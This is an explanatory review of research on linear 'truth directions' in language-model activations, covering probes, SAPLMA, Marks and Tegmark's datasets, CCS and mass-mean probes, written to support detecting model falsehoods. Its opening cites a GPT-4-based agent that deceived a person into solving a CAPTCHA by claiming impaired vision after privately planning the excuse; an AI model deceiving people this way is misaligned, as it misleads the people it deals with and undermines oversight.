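# Evidence for a linear truth direction that generalizes across datasets in language models

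## What a truth direction is and what would count as evidence for one

When a language model processes a sentence such as "The city of Paris is in France", it computes long lists of numbers, each of which can be treated as a point in a space. A truth direction is a direction in that space along which true statements lie further than false ones, whatever the statements are about.

Interest in truth directions comes largely from the problem of language models producing false statements. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) cites an agent built on GPT-4 that got a person to help it with a CAPTCHA by claiming to have impaired vision. The agent's private reasoning included a plan to invent an excuse, so there was written evidence of the falsehood. Often there is no such evidence, and a truth direction might let an observer compare the model's statement with its internal state instead.

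### How a sentence becomes activations

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer splits text into tokens (words, parts of words or punctuation marks) and looks up a vector, an ordered list of numbers, for each token. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. The model then uses the last token's final vector to compute a probability for every possible next token. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) gives the example "New Orleans is in", after which "Louisiana" should get a high probability and "banana" a low one.

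Two things happen in each layer. Attention heads, small units that run in parallel, copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. A feed-forward network then transforms each token's vector on its own. Both steps add their output to the existing vector, as the equations in Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, make explicit:

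vector after the layer = vector before the layer + output of the attention heads + output of the feed-forward network

The running sum for each token is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a channel through which all the layers communicate and which does no processing itself. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, while a single attention head often works with only 64 or 128. Layers read from the stream and write to it using linear operations (weighted sums). This is one reason to look for a truth direction, because an early layer could record that a statement is true by adding a certain vector, and a later layer could read that record with a weighted sum.

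An activation, or hidden state, is the vector that a model computes for one token at one layer. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the main model in Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions. If "The city of Paris is in France." is eight tokens long, the model produces 256 activations for it, or about a million numbers. Researchers usually keep only the final token's activation at each layer, because attention heads copy information only forward and an earlier token therefore cannot carry information about the whole sentence. For LLaMA-2-13B, Marks and Tegmark used the activation at the closing full stop at layer 15.

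### Linear probes and their scores

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a model's activations while the model itself stays fixed. It sees only the activation, never the sentence. A linear probe is the simplest kind. It holds one weight for each dimension of the activation, and its score is the weighted sum

score = w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

where x is the activation, w the list of weights and d the number of dimensions. Poulis and colleagues first subtract the average training activation from every x, so that zero marks the middle of the data. They then pass the score through the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−score)), which turns it into a probability that the statement is true. A positive score means "true" and a negative one "false".

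The same w gives both a direction and a boundary. In two dimensions with w = (2, 1), an activation at (1, 1) scores 3, and one at (−1, −1) scores −3. The points that score zero, such as (1, −2) and (−1, 2), form a line through the origin at right angles to w. Moving along that line does not change the score, while moving along w changes it fastest. In 4,096 dimensions, the boundary is a flat surface of 4,095 dimensions, called a hyperplane, and w is the candidate truth direction. Researchers choose w in several ways. Logistic regression adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit the labels, the mass-mean probe takes the difference between the average true and the average false activation, and contrast-consistent search (CCS) works without labels.

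Many studies report a probe's success as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Suppose two true statements score 5 and 2, and two false ones score 3 and 1. The true statement scores higher in three of the four true–false pairs (all but 2 against 3), so the AUROC is 0.75. Accuracy with the cut-off at zero would be only 50%, because all four scores are positive. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not on a cut-off. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A value of 0 means that every false statement scores higher than every true one, so the probe separates the two groups completely but with the labels reversed.

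Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of activations varies most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. It doesn't use labels, so if true and false statements form separate clusters on a plot of the first two components, truth or something correlated with it is among the largest differences in the data. This depends on the dataset, because if statements vary more in topic or sentence structure than in truth, the first two components may not separate true from false. Marks and Tegmark deliberately built their datasets from fixed templates to have little of this other variation.

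### Four things called truth

Marks and Tegmark use "truth" to mean only factuality, which is whether a declarative statement is true or false. "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" is false in this sense, regardless of who produces it or why. They exclude three other notions that are also often called "truth".

The truth of a statement differs from the correctness of an answer. "What country is Paris in? France" contains a correct answer, but the text as a whole is not a statement and has no truth value. Poulis and colleagues similarly distinguish the truth of a statement in the model's input from the correctness of the model's own output, which a parallel line of research studies. Truth also differs from honesty, which is whether a speaker's assertions match what the speaker believes. Someone who dislikes a plan and says "I like that plan" is being dishonest, but someone who sincerely repeats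 an error is being honest even though the statement is false.

Compliance is the easiest of these to confuse with factuality in a model trained to follow instructions. In Marks and Tegmark's example, a model is told to give an incorrect answer when asked what country Paris is in, and it replies "Paris is in Egypt". The reply is false, but it follows the instruction and deceives nobody. A probe for factuality should give it a low score, whereas a probe that had picked up compliance might give it a high one. On a dataset of plain statements with no instructions, the two probes could be indistinguishable.

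### Five claims of rising strength

The philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for when a model's internal representation should count as a belief, all matters of degree: accuracy, coherence (consistency across negation, rephrasing and logical combination), uniformity across subjects, and use by the model. The case for a truth direction consists of five claims that resemble these criteria and need different evidence.

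| Claim | Result that would support it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Truth is decodable from activations | A probe labels unseen statements correctly, well beyond what their wording alone allows | No probe, however flexible, does better than the wording |
| Truth is decodable linearly | A linear probe does about as well as a more flexible one | A flexible probe clearly beats every linear one |
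| One probe works across datasets | Without retraining, the probe labels statements on new topics and in new forms | On new datasets its accuracy falls to chance or below |
| The direction follows truth and not a correlate | Where truth and the correlate part, the probe follows truth | Where they part, the probe follows the correlate |
| The model uses the direction | Shifting activations along it changes what the model treats as true | Erasing it leaves the model's true/false judgments unchanged |

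A probe can decode truth labels accurately for reasons that have little to do with the model. A flexible probe may memorize its training examples. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes a control for this: train the same probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract that accuracy from the accuracy on the real ones. The difference tends to be much larger for linear probes than for non-linear ones. The wording of the statements may also be enough to predict the labels. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained classifiers only on short runs of characters and words from Marks and Tegmark's statements. Their accuracy was near chance on most of the datasets, including 46% on city locations. It reached 99% and 97% on the two datasets that compare numbers ("x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y"), so a probe accuracy of 99% on those two is almost no evidence about the model.

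Comparing linear probes with more flexible ones on the same activations helps test whether the truth signal is linear. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) reports one result that counts against linearity. The probes were trained on activations from prompts that ended in a true/false evaluation token, then tested on activations from prompts without one. In the small model Gemma-2-2b-it, a non-linear probe did much better than all the linear ones, so a single direction had missed part of the signal that transferred. This advantage did not hold across models. Transfer was near chance on Llama-3.2-3b, and no probe did significantly better than chance on Qwen-2.5-3b.

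An in-distribution test uses held-out statements from the training dataset, so the template and topic stay the same. Evidence that a truth direction generalizes across datasets requires an out-of-distribution test, which uses statements of another kind. The probe's accuracy on those statements is its transfer. Garg's wording-only classifiers, trained on the number comparisons, scored 49% on statements about the meanings of Spanish words, while Marks and Tegmark's probes scored 97% with the same training data. This supports the case for a truth direction, because cues in the wording did not carry over and so cannot explain the probes' transfer. A probe with an AUROC near 0 on a new dataset ranks nearly all false statements above true ones, so its scores are still informative. But Herrmann and Levinstein count a direction that flips with the subject as a different way of decoding, and so as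 a failure of uniformity.

A probe that transfers well across datasets may still be tracking something other than truth. The most obvious alternative is probability, since models often assign high probability to true sentences. Marks and Tegmark measured the correlation between the truth of a statement and the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to it. It was 0.85 for plain statements about cities but −0.63 for the same statements with "not" inserted, because after "The city of Paris is not in" the model still gives "France" the highest probability of any country. A probe that tracked probability would therefore tend to get the negated statements wrong. Other alternatives are harder to rule out. Researchers need statements whose truth nobody disputes to train and test a probe, and Herrmann and Levinstein point out that on such data truth coincides with "true and easily verifiable online"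 and with "true and believed by most Westerners". Marks and Tegmark concede that they cannot distinguish truth from "commonly believed" with their own data. Researchers therefore support the claim that a probe tracks truth by ruling out specific alternatives one at a time, and some of these may have no practical test.

Whether a model uses a direction is a separate question from what the direction represents. A model could rely heavily on a direction that encodes plausibility, or represent truth very accurately in a direction that no later layer uses. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner mechanisms of models, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that high probe accuracy shows that a property can be decoded, but not that the model depends on it. Belinkov reviews experiments that erased grammatical information, such as parts of speech, from a model's activations.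 Properties that probes could decode very well sometimes mattered little to the model's predictions. Researchers usually test whether a model uses a truth direction by steering, which means adding a vector to the activations while the model runs. The results are harder to interpret than those for grammar. If an experimenter changes the model's representation of "People" from plural to singular, the next verb should change from "are" to "is". Changing what a model holds true has no such fixed consequence because, as Herrmann and Levinstein note, accurate beliefs help a system that aims to deceive as much as one that aims to inform.

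### Why accuracy on the training dataset settles so little

Most probing experiments start by measuring in-distribution accuracy. If the wording of the statements does not explain it, high accuracy supports the first two claims, that some information separating true from false in that dataset is present and that a linear probe can read it. High accuracy cannot support the other three claims, as a small invented example shows.

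In a simplified example, each activation has two coordinates. The first, t, is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. The second, a, is +1 when the statement pairs a city with its own country and −1 when it does not, a feature that Marks and Tegmark call "close association". A probe with weights (w₁, w₂) labels a statement true when the score w₁t + w₂a is positive. In a dataset of plain statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", a always equals t, so the score is (w₁ + w₂)t. Every probe whose weights have a positive sum is then 100% accurate, and the data give no reason to prefer one to another. Inserting "not" into each statement flips its truth value but leaves the association unchanged, so a = −t and the score becomes (w₁ − w₂)t. The probe (1, 0), which uses only truth, is still always right, while (0, 1), which uses only association, is always wrong, and (1, 1) gives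 every statement a score of zero.

Real probes have failed in this way. Herrmann and Levinstein report that classifiers of an early design had over 80% accuracy on a dataset of common facts, but that adding negated statements lowered their accuracy to 40–60%, depending on the layer and the training method. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on plain statements about cities. From layer 4, the probes were nearly perfect on held-out statements of the same kind, yet between layers 4 and 10 their AUROC on the negated versions was close to 0. The probes got both right only in the middle layers. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) cites failures on negation as a reason to prioritize out-of-distribution transfer over in-distribution performance.

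## Supervised classifiers that predict truth from hidden states

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) used statements with known truth labels to train a classifier that predicts whether a statement is true or false from a language model's activations alone. They named it SAPLMA (Statement Accuracy Prediction based on Language Model Activations), and much of the later work on truth probes builds on it or tests its limits.

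They wanted to flag false statements that a model had just written. This requires that a model can write a falsehood and still represent it internally as false. One possible reason is that a model commits to one token at a time. After "Pluto is the", the word "smallest" is plausible because Pluto used to be the smallest planet, but few true sentences begin with "Pluto is the smallest". GPT-4 continued with "dwarf planet in our solar system", which made the sentence false. Once "smallest" was written, the model had no easy way to avoid the error, but its activations at the end of the sentence could still reflect it.

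### The SAPLMA experiment

The dataset has 6,084 statements, about half of them true, on six topics: cities (1,458), companies (1,200), animals (1,008), chemical elements (930), inventions (876) and scientific facts (612). For the first five, Azaria and Mitchell filled sentence templates from tables. For example, they made a false version of "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" by replacing the 1 with 34, a number taken from another row at random. The scientific facts are worded more freely. ChatGPT supplied well-known facts and their opposites, such as "The sky is often cloudy when it's going to rain" and the same sentence with "clear". Two people checked these statements, and the researchers dropped 48 that at least one of them questioned.

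The two models, Meta's OPT-6.7b and Llama 2 7b, each have 32 layers with 4,096 dimensions. Azaria and Mitchell expected early layers to process low-level features of the text and the last layer to be used mainly for predicting the next token. They did not know which layer in between would be best, so they trained separate classifiers on layers 16, 20, 24, 28 and 32, using the activation of the statement's final token.

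Each classifier is a small neural network with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and replaces negative results with zero, which makes the network non-linear. The network outputs a probability that the statement is true. It has about 1.1 million parameters, while a linear probe on the same activation has 4,097. The researchers trained each classifier for five epochs, or passes through the data, and did not tune any settings.

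They tested each classifier on a topic left out of its training data. For cities, for example, they trained it on the other five topics and tested it on all the city statements. They did this three times for each topic with different random starting weights and averaged the accuracies.

There were three kinds of baseline. The first trained the same network on the activations of BERT, an older and smaller language model. The second gave OPT-6.7b three or five labelled examples from the test topic and compared the probabilities it assigned to "true" and "false" for a new statement. The third compared the probability of the statement after "It is true that" with its probability after "It is false that". The table gives percentage accuracy on the held-out topic, where chance is roughly 50.

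| Method | Cities | Inventions | Elements | Animals | Companies | Facts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7b, layer 16 | 92 | 89 | 69 | 78 | 87 | 83 | 83 |
| Llama 2 7b, layer 20 | 88 | 85 | 70 | 78 | 83 | 81 | 81 |
| Llama 2 7b, layer 24 | 87 | 78 | 68 | 74 | 71 | 79 | 76 |
| Llama 2 7b, layer 28 | 81 | 72 | 68 | 72 | 69 | 77 | 73 |
| Llama 2 7b, layer 32 | 76 | 67 | 68 | 73 | 67 | 74 | 71 |
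| OPT-6.7b, layer 16 | 74 | 64 | 56 | 58 | 76 | 62 | 65 |
| OPT-6.7b, layer 20 | 81 | 73 | 62 | 61 | 81 | 68 | 71 |
| OPT-6.7b, layer 24 | 80 | 67 | 62 | 58 | 78 | 69 | 69 |
| OPT-6.7b, layer 28 | 77 | 58 | 59 | 58 | 72 | 66 | 65 |
| OPT-6.7b, layer 32 | 78 | 57 | 58 | 60 | 69 | 65 | 64 |
| BERT activations | 54 | 55 | 56 | 52 | 55 | 53 | 54 |
| OPT-6.7b, three examples | 54 | 48 | 57 | 57 | 55 | 52 | 54 |
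| OPT-6.7b, "It is true that" | 52 | 51 | 57 | 49 | 69 | 58 | 56 |

Classifier accuracy peaked in the middle layers of Llama 2 and slightly later in OPT, then fell towards the last layer. Azaria and Mitchell conjecture that accuracy was lower on elements and animals because the models' training text covered these topics less well than cities and companies. If so, the low scores reflect gaps in the models' knowledge, and the same method should be more accurate on a model that has learned more about these topics.

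Two of the comparisons make it less likely that the classifier relied on wording or memorization. The same network stayed near chance when its input was BERT's activations for the same sentences. When Azaria and Mitchell retrained the classifier on randomly shuffled labels, its accuracy on the training data was 62.5%, compared with 86.4% for the real labels (OPT, layer 20), so five epochs were not enough for the network to memorize arbitrary answers.

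The probability that OPT assigns to a whole sentence depends heavily on the sentence's length and on how common its words are. OPT gave "The Earth is flat" a probability about 18,000 times that of "The world is round and rotates", while the classifier gave the first a 3% chance of being true and the second 62%. The classifier also made mistakes on rare words, giving "Kevin Durant is a basketeer" (a basketball player) only a 5% chance of being true.

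### How far these results reach

The experiment supports the claim that truth can be decoded from activations, and it shows that a classifier trained on some topics works on others. It can't show that a single direction separates true from false statements, because a network of this kind can draw a curved boundary or apply different rules in different regions of activation space. Later work did find a linear signal in the same dataset. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe and a SAPLMA-style network on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and both had an AUROC of at least 0.96. However, the training and test statements came from the same mix of topics, so this result didn't test whether either classifier generalizes to new topics.

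The experiment also provides little evidence about transfer between sentence forms. Five of the six topics consist of short template sentences that assign a property to a thing. The scientific facts are a partial exception, and the 83% accuracy on them with Llama 2 is some evidence that the classifier didn't depend on the templates. But Herrmann and Levinstein found that this early design failed on negated statements.

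In a harder test, Azaria and Mitchell gave OPT-6.7b a true statement, let it write the next sentence, and had three people fact-check the results, which produced 245 labelled statements. Classifiers trained on all six topics were at best 64% accurate on these, with an AUROC of 0.76. The classifiers labelled about 70% of the statements true, although only 49% were. Using 30% of the statements to choose a stricter cut-off raised accuracy on the rest to 71%, so the classifiers' ranking of statements had transferred better than their cut-off. Some of the human labels were debatable. For example, the judges marked "Lima gets an average of 1 hour of sunshine per day" as false, but it is true in winter.

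### Plausible falsehoods and model-written answers

Random substitution produces some absurd statements, such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion". A classifier might detect absurdity but be of little use for detecting the errors a model would actually make. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) tested this possibility in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* after reproducing the original results, with averages within 0.2 percentage points at each model's best layer.

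They built more plausible false statements using perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model. If the model gives every token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10, and less expected text scores higher. For each true statement, they put every other value from the table into the same template and measured the model's perplexity on each version. They kept a fact only if the true version was among the 10% with the lowest perplexity, which they took as a sign that the model knew the fact. They then sampled a false version from those with a perplexity less than 1.1 times that of the true one, favouring the lowest. For "Tantalum has the symbol Ta", the original false symbol was Cs (caesium), and the new one was Tm (thulium).

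Classifiers trained on the original data averaged 74% accuracy on the new statements with Llama 2 at layer 16, down from 83% on the original ones. With OPT at layer 20, average accuracy fell from 71% to 65%. Accuracy on cities barely changed with Llama 2 (89%), while accuracy on animals fell from 78% to 58%, though on only 116 statements. Absurdity had probably helped, but it does not account for most of the result. The new false statements often had lower perplexity than the true ones, so a classifier that only tracked how expected a sentence was would have done badly.

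A second dataset gave much worse results. Servedio and colleagues had each model answer TriviaQA quiz questions ten times in full sentences, and GPT-4o mini marked the answers. They kept only the questions the model got right about half the time, which left roughly 5,000 statements per model. Classifiers trained on answers to questions from 13 quiz websites and tested on the 14th averaged at most 59% with Llama 2 and 58% with OPT. Adjusting the cut-off did not help. On answers to questions from two other datasets, TruthfulQA and SQuAD 2.0, classifiers trained on the same kind of answers were close to chance.

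The researchers conclude that these classifiers are inadequate for checking a model's own output in realistic conditions. The result is much weaker evidence against a truth representation, because of how they chose the questions. They regard a mix of right and wrong answers as a sign that the model knows the fact but tends to hallucinate, but it could equally mean that the model is undecided. If Llama 2 is undecided about whether Roquefort is made from sheep's or cow's milk, a classifier that perfectly detected what the model holds true would give both answers similar scores, as this one did (0.79 for sheep's milk and 0.85 for cow's).

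Indecision can't explain all of the results, though. The classifier scored "The milk of sheep is used to make 'Roquefort Cheese'" at only 0.49, although it states the same fact as the sentence that scored 0.79. If the classifier measured whether the model represents a fact as true, its score should not depend on word order. The two new datasets also differ in sentence format, since one uses templates and the other free-form sentences, as well as in how reliably the model gets the facts right. Separating these explanations would require testing free-form statements about facts that the model reliably gets right.

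### Reworded and corrupted statements

Haller and colleagues altered statements in ways meant to preserve their meaning and measured whether true and false ones remained separable. The changes included one to five random typos, stray punctuation marks as often as every five characters, inverted word order in the style of Yoda, and machine translation into French and Spanish. They also negated statements, which reverses the truth value. They tested ten models from four families on four datasets, including Azaria and Mitchell's.

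Unlike in a transfer test, they retrained the probe on each altered version of the data. A probe trained on clean text may fail on text with typos because the signal lies in another direction. If a probe trained on text with typos also fails, that kind of probe can't find the signal in those activations.

Haller and colleagues plotted each probe's AUROC against the average perplexity of the altered text and fitted a straight line. A steeper downward slope means separability falls faster as the text becomes less familiar. To check whether perplexity measures familiarity, they used OLMo, whose training data is public. Altered datasets with higher perplexity shared fewer short runs of text with that data (correlation −0.69).

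For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on Azaria and Mitchell's statements, the slopes were −0.43 and −0.46 for the two activation probes. The decline was steeper on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, at −1.76 for the non-linear probe. Slopes also varied widely between models on Azaria and Mitchell's statements, with −1.53 for Llama 3.1 70B but only −0.07 for Gemma-3 4B, which is within one standard error of zero. Translation lowered AUROC sharply without raising perplexity, so unfamiliarity as measured here isn't the only cause of lower AUROC. Negation had no effect on the retrained probes, which suggests that earlier failures on negation came from the probes and that the activations still contained the information.

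These results could mean that the model's representation of truth breaks down on unfamiliar text, or that the model no longer recognizes the fact. Haller and colleagues favour a version of the second reading and describe the problem as brittle knowledge. Their third method supports this reading. They showed the model each statement with the options "correct" and "incorrect" and six worked examples, and used the probability of "correct" as the score. On Azaria and Mitchell's statements, this score had a slope of −0.64, steeper than the slope for either activation probe. The model's answers thus got worse along with the probes, as one would expect if it had trouble identifying the fact.

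They also repeated the analysis on only the MMLU questions that the model had answered correctly. AUROC was higher on these, but it declined at least as steeply (−0.67, compared with −0.53 for all questions). This rules out the simplest explanation, that the model had never learned the facts. But the model had answered the questions in their original wording, so it may not have been able to recognize the same facts in the altered statements. Some alterations may also have changed a statement's meaning but not its label. For example, a typo in "Ta" would make "Tantalum has the symbol Ta" false, but it would still be labeled true. The experiment is therefore mainly evidence against robust knowledge. It would be evidence against a truth representation only if the probe failed on altered statements that the model itself still labeled correctly.

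### Whether activations add to what the model says

Azaria and Mitchell's classifier beat prompting 71% to 54% with OPT, which suggested that the model's activations contained knowledge missing from its answers. But the gap may have been due more to OPT's difficulty with true/false questions than to hidden knowledge. On the same dataset, Haller and colleagues found that activation probes and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's own "correct" or "incorrect" judgments both reached an AUROC of at least 0.96.

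Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) found a larger gap in *Correctness Is a Direction*. They took 50 questions with right and wrong answers, averaged the difference in activations between the right and wrong answers, and scored new answers by their position along the resulting direction. With Llama 3.1 8B, this method picked the right answer to 80% of TruthfulQA questions, compared with 29% for picking the answer with the highest probability per token. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the figures were 59% and 46%.

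The baseline makes these gaps hard to interpret. The probability of an answer's text depends on its phrasing as well as its truth, and measuring it is not the same as asking the model which answer is right. The direction was also learned from 50 labelled examples from the benchmark, while the baseline used none. When Armstrong and colleagues used the science-question direction to choose among five answers that a model had written, accuracy was 35.3%, slightly below the 36.0% from taking the model's most likely answer. Always choosing the best of the five would have given 46.7%. They attribute the failure to a mismatch in format, since the direction came from short answers and the model's own answers were longer and more varied.

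A fairer comparison adds activations to a predictor that already uses the model's outputs and measures the improvement. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) makes this comparison for a Qwen and a Llama model. On multiple-choice questions, activations raised the AUROC for detecting errors by 0.029 and 0.060. On a task about whether an identifier exists in a knowledge base, the gains were only 0.002 and 0.004, but a predictor using the identifier alone already reached an AUROC of 0.98 for Qwen, leaving little room for improvement. All four gains were statistically distinguishable from zero.

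*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares activations with features of the question, such as its subject and difficulty category, as predictors of whether the model's answer will be correct. Activations improved prediction accuracy by 2.4 percentage points overall, which is within the noise between test runs, and lowered it by 2.5 points on obscure questions. The paper contrasts this with refusal, where the model's own computation determines the outcome, so its activations must carry that information. Whether an answer is correct depends on the world, and the model need not represent it.

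These small gains are compatible with a truth representation. A model computes its outputs from its activations, so if it represents truth and answers accordingly, the activations should add little to the answers. Small gains do limit how useful a probe would be for catching honest mistakes. However, the gains are not always small. Servedio and colleagues cite experiments in which probes detected knowledge that models failed to express.

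## Mass-mean probes and transfer between simple true/false datasets

Azaria and Mitchell's experiment did not show whether a single direction separates true from false statements that differ in both subject and structure. Marks and Tegmark tested this directly, using only linear probes on the activations of LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

### Why the statements are simple

| Dataset | Example | Label |
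|---|---|---|
| Cities | The city of Baghdad is in China. | False |
| Negated cities | The city of Paris is not in Australia. | True |
| Spanish–English translations | The Spanish word "silla" means "neighbor". | False |
| Negated translations | The Spanish word "nariz" does not mean "giraffe". | True |
| Larger than | Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four. | False |
| Smaller than | Fifty-four is smaller than eighty-one. | True |
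| Conjunctions of city statements | It is the case both that … and that … | True if both parts are |
| Disjunctions of city statements | It is the case either that … or that … | True if at least one part is |
| Companies | ArcelorMittal has headquarters in Luxembourg. | True |
| Common claims | Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable. | True |
| Factual recall | Olaus Rudbeck spoke the language Swedish. | True |

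Marks and Tegmark wrote the first eight datasets from templates and adapted the last three from earlier work. They chose facts the models were very likely to know, because an error on an obscure statement could reflect missing knowledge. The datasets differ a lot from one another.

Several details of the datasets' construction remove shortcuts that a probe could learn instead of truth. Every city has more than 500,000 inhabitants and a name unique on the list. For the false statements about cities, Marks and Tegmark drew countries in proportion to how often they occur in the true ones. Otherwise statements ending in "China" might have been true more often, and a probe could have learned that. Marks, who speaks Spanish, checked the translations by hand and deleted words with more than one good translation. In the conjunctions, each part is true with probability 1/√2, or about 71%, so half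 of the conjunctions are true. In the disjunctions, each part is true about 29% of the time, so half of those are true as well.

The number comparisons use the 45 number words from fifty-one to ninety-nine that are not multiples of ten, and each ordered pair appears once (45 × 44 = 1,980 statements). The range is narrow so that the size of the numbers does not hide any separation by truth in the plots. An earlier 13B model in the LLaMA family represented the difference between one and ten as much larger than the difference between fifty and sixty, so with a wider range, size would have been the largest source of variation.

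The three borrowed datasets are less tidy and are used only for testing. The company statements come from Azaria and Mitchell. GPT-3 wrote the 4,450 common claims, and people labelled them. Some are debatable, as the tomato example shows. The largest set has 31,960 statements, each either a simple fact or a version of one with a wrong value.

### Where the principal components align and where they don't

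Marks and Tegmark chose which layer to plot by swapping activations between true and false prompts and recording which swaps changed the model's answer. When they plotted activations from the last word of each statement instead of the closing full stop, the first two principal components sometimes grouped statements by that word, for example putting all statements ending in "China" together whether or not they were true.

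In the 13B and 70B models, true and false statements in the template datasets formed separate clusters on the first two principal components, but the direction separating them could still have differed between datasets. To check, Marks and Tegmark plotted other datasets on the principal components of the city statements. In the 13B model, the first of these components also separated true from false statements in several other datasets, including some of the borrowed ones.

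True and false statements did not always separate along the same direction across datasets. At layer 12 of the 13B model, the axis separating true from false city statements was roughly perpendicular to the axis for negated city statements. In the same model, "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated along opposite directions, so true "larger than" statements lay on the same side as false "smaller than" statements. In the 70B model, both kinds of comparison separated along a common direction.

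Marks and Tegmark explain these patterns with a second feature whose relation to truth changes between datasets. For cities, it could be the close association between a city and its own country. Suppose that truth shifts an activation by p along one axis and association shifts it by q along another at right angles to it. The step from the average false statement to the average true one then points along

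(p, q) for plain statements, and (p, −q) for negated ones.

The dot product of the two axes is p² − q². It is zero when the two features are equally strong, so the axes are perpendicular. It is negative when association is stronger, so the axes point in largely opposite directions, and positive when truth is stronger, so they roughly align. In the 13B model, the axes for plain and negated cities were opposed in early layers, perpendicular in the middle layers and aligned in later ones. This is what one would expect if early layers mainly represent association and later layers represent truth more strongly. For the number comparisons, the second feature could be whether the first number is bigger, which is the case in true "larger than" statements and false "smaller than" statements.

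### Three ways to choose a direction

The plots suggest a direction but don't fix it exactly. Marks and Tegmark compared three methods of choosing one.

Logistic regression minimizes an average loss, which is −log p for each true statement and −log(1 − p) for each false one, where p is the probe's probability that the statement is true. With fewer statements than dimensions, some boundary nearly always separates the training data perfectly, whatever the labels are. Without a penalty on large weights, logistic regression then approaches the boundary with the widest gap between the nearest true and false statements, so a few borderline statements can determine the direction.

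Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaces truth labels with pairs of statements of which exactly one is true, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and the same sentence with "not". If a probe gives the two statements probabilities p and p′ of being true, CCS looks for weights that minimize

(p + p′ − 1)² + min(p, p′)²

averaged over all pairs. The first term is small when the probabilities add up to one, as they should for opposites. The second prevents the probe from answering 0.5 every time. A pair with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 costs 0.01, one with 0.5 and 0.5 costs 0.25, and one with 0.9 and 0.9 costs 1.45. Before fitting, the method subtracts the average activation of each group separately, because the presence of "not" would otherwise solve the task on its own. CCS can't determine which end of its direction means "true", since swapping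 p and p′ in every pair leaves the cost unchanged. Marks and Tegmark paired plain with negated cities, and "larger than" with "smaller than".

The mass-mean probe is the simplest of the three and involves no optimization. If μ⁺ is the average activation of the true statements and μ⁻ that of the false ones, its direction is

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

and a new activation x, after centring, gets the score θ·x. Every training statement contributes equally to θ, however close it lies to the boundary.

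For new statements from the same dataset, Marks and Tegmark use a corrected direction, Σ⁻¹θ, where Σ is the within-class covariance matrix. This matrix describes how much each coordinate of the activations varies around the mean of its class (true or false), and which coordinates vary together. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to combinations of coordinates that vary a lot for reasons unrelated to truth.

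The corrected probe is linear discriminant analysis, which Ronald Fisher published in 1936. It picks the direction with the largest ratio of the squared distance between the two group averages to the variance within the groups. Marks and Tegmark also prove that if both groups follow normal distributions with the same covariance, logistic regression with unlimited data finds the direction of Σ⁻¹θ. Logistic regression therefore makes the correction implicitly.

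### A more accurate probe can transfer worse

A simplified example in two dimensions shows what the correction does. The first coordinate carries truth, and the second carries some other feature, such as the formality of the wording. True statements average (1, 0) and false ones (−1, 0), so θ = (2, 0), which points exactly along the truth axis. Within each group, both coordinates have variance 2 and their covariance is 1.5:

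Σ = [[2, 1.5], [1.5, 2]]

The positive covariance means that formal statements also tend to score high on the first coordinate, whether they are true or not. The inverse is

Σ⁻¹ = (1/1.75) × [[2, −1.5], [−1.5, 2]]

which gives Σ⁻¹θ = (4, −3)/1.75. The corrected probe points along (4, −3), 37° away from the truth axis. It subtracts some of the formality coordinate in order to cancel the part of the first coordinate that comes from formality.

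If the groups are normally distributed, a probe's accuracy depends on the average score of the true statements divided by the standard deviation of the scores within a group. For (4, −3), the average is 4 and the variance is 16 × 2 + 9 × 2 − 24 × 1.5 = 14. The ratio is 4/√14 = 1.07, which gives an accuracy of 86%, the share of a normal distribution that lies below the point 1.07 standard deviations above its mean. For θ, scaled to (1, 0), the ratio is 1/√2 = 0.71, which gives an accuracy of 76%.

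Now suppose formal statements in a new dataset tend to score low on the first coordinate, so the covariance is −1.5. The corrected probe still subtracts formality, which now adds noise instead of removing it.

| Probe direction | Variance of scores, training data | Accuracy | Variance of scores, new data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ, along (1, 0) | 2 | 76% | 2 | 76% |
| Σ⁻¹θ, along (4, −3) | 14 | 86% | 86 | 67% |

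Plain θ is more accurate than the corrected probe, Σ⁻¹θ, once the covariance falls below 0.75, half its original value, even if its sign stays the same. When the covariance is zero, the corrected probe scores 71%. This is why Marks and Tegmark use Σ⁻¹θ on held-out statements from the training dataset but plain θ on every other dataset.

Plain θ ignores irrelevant variation within the true and false groups, but it picks up any feature whose average differs between them. If the true statements in the example averaged (1, 1) and the false ones (−1, −1), θ would point halfway between the truth and formality directions. A probe trained only on plain city statements picks up city–country association in the same way.

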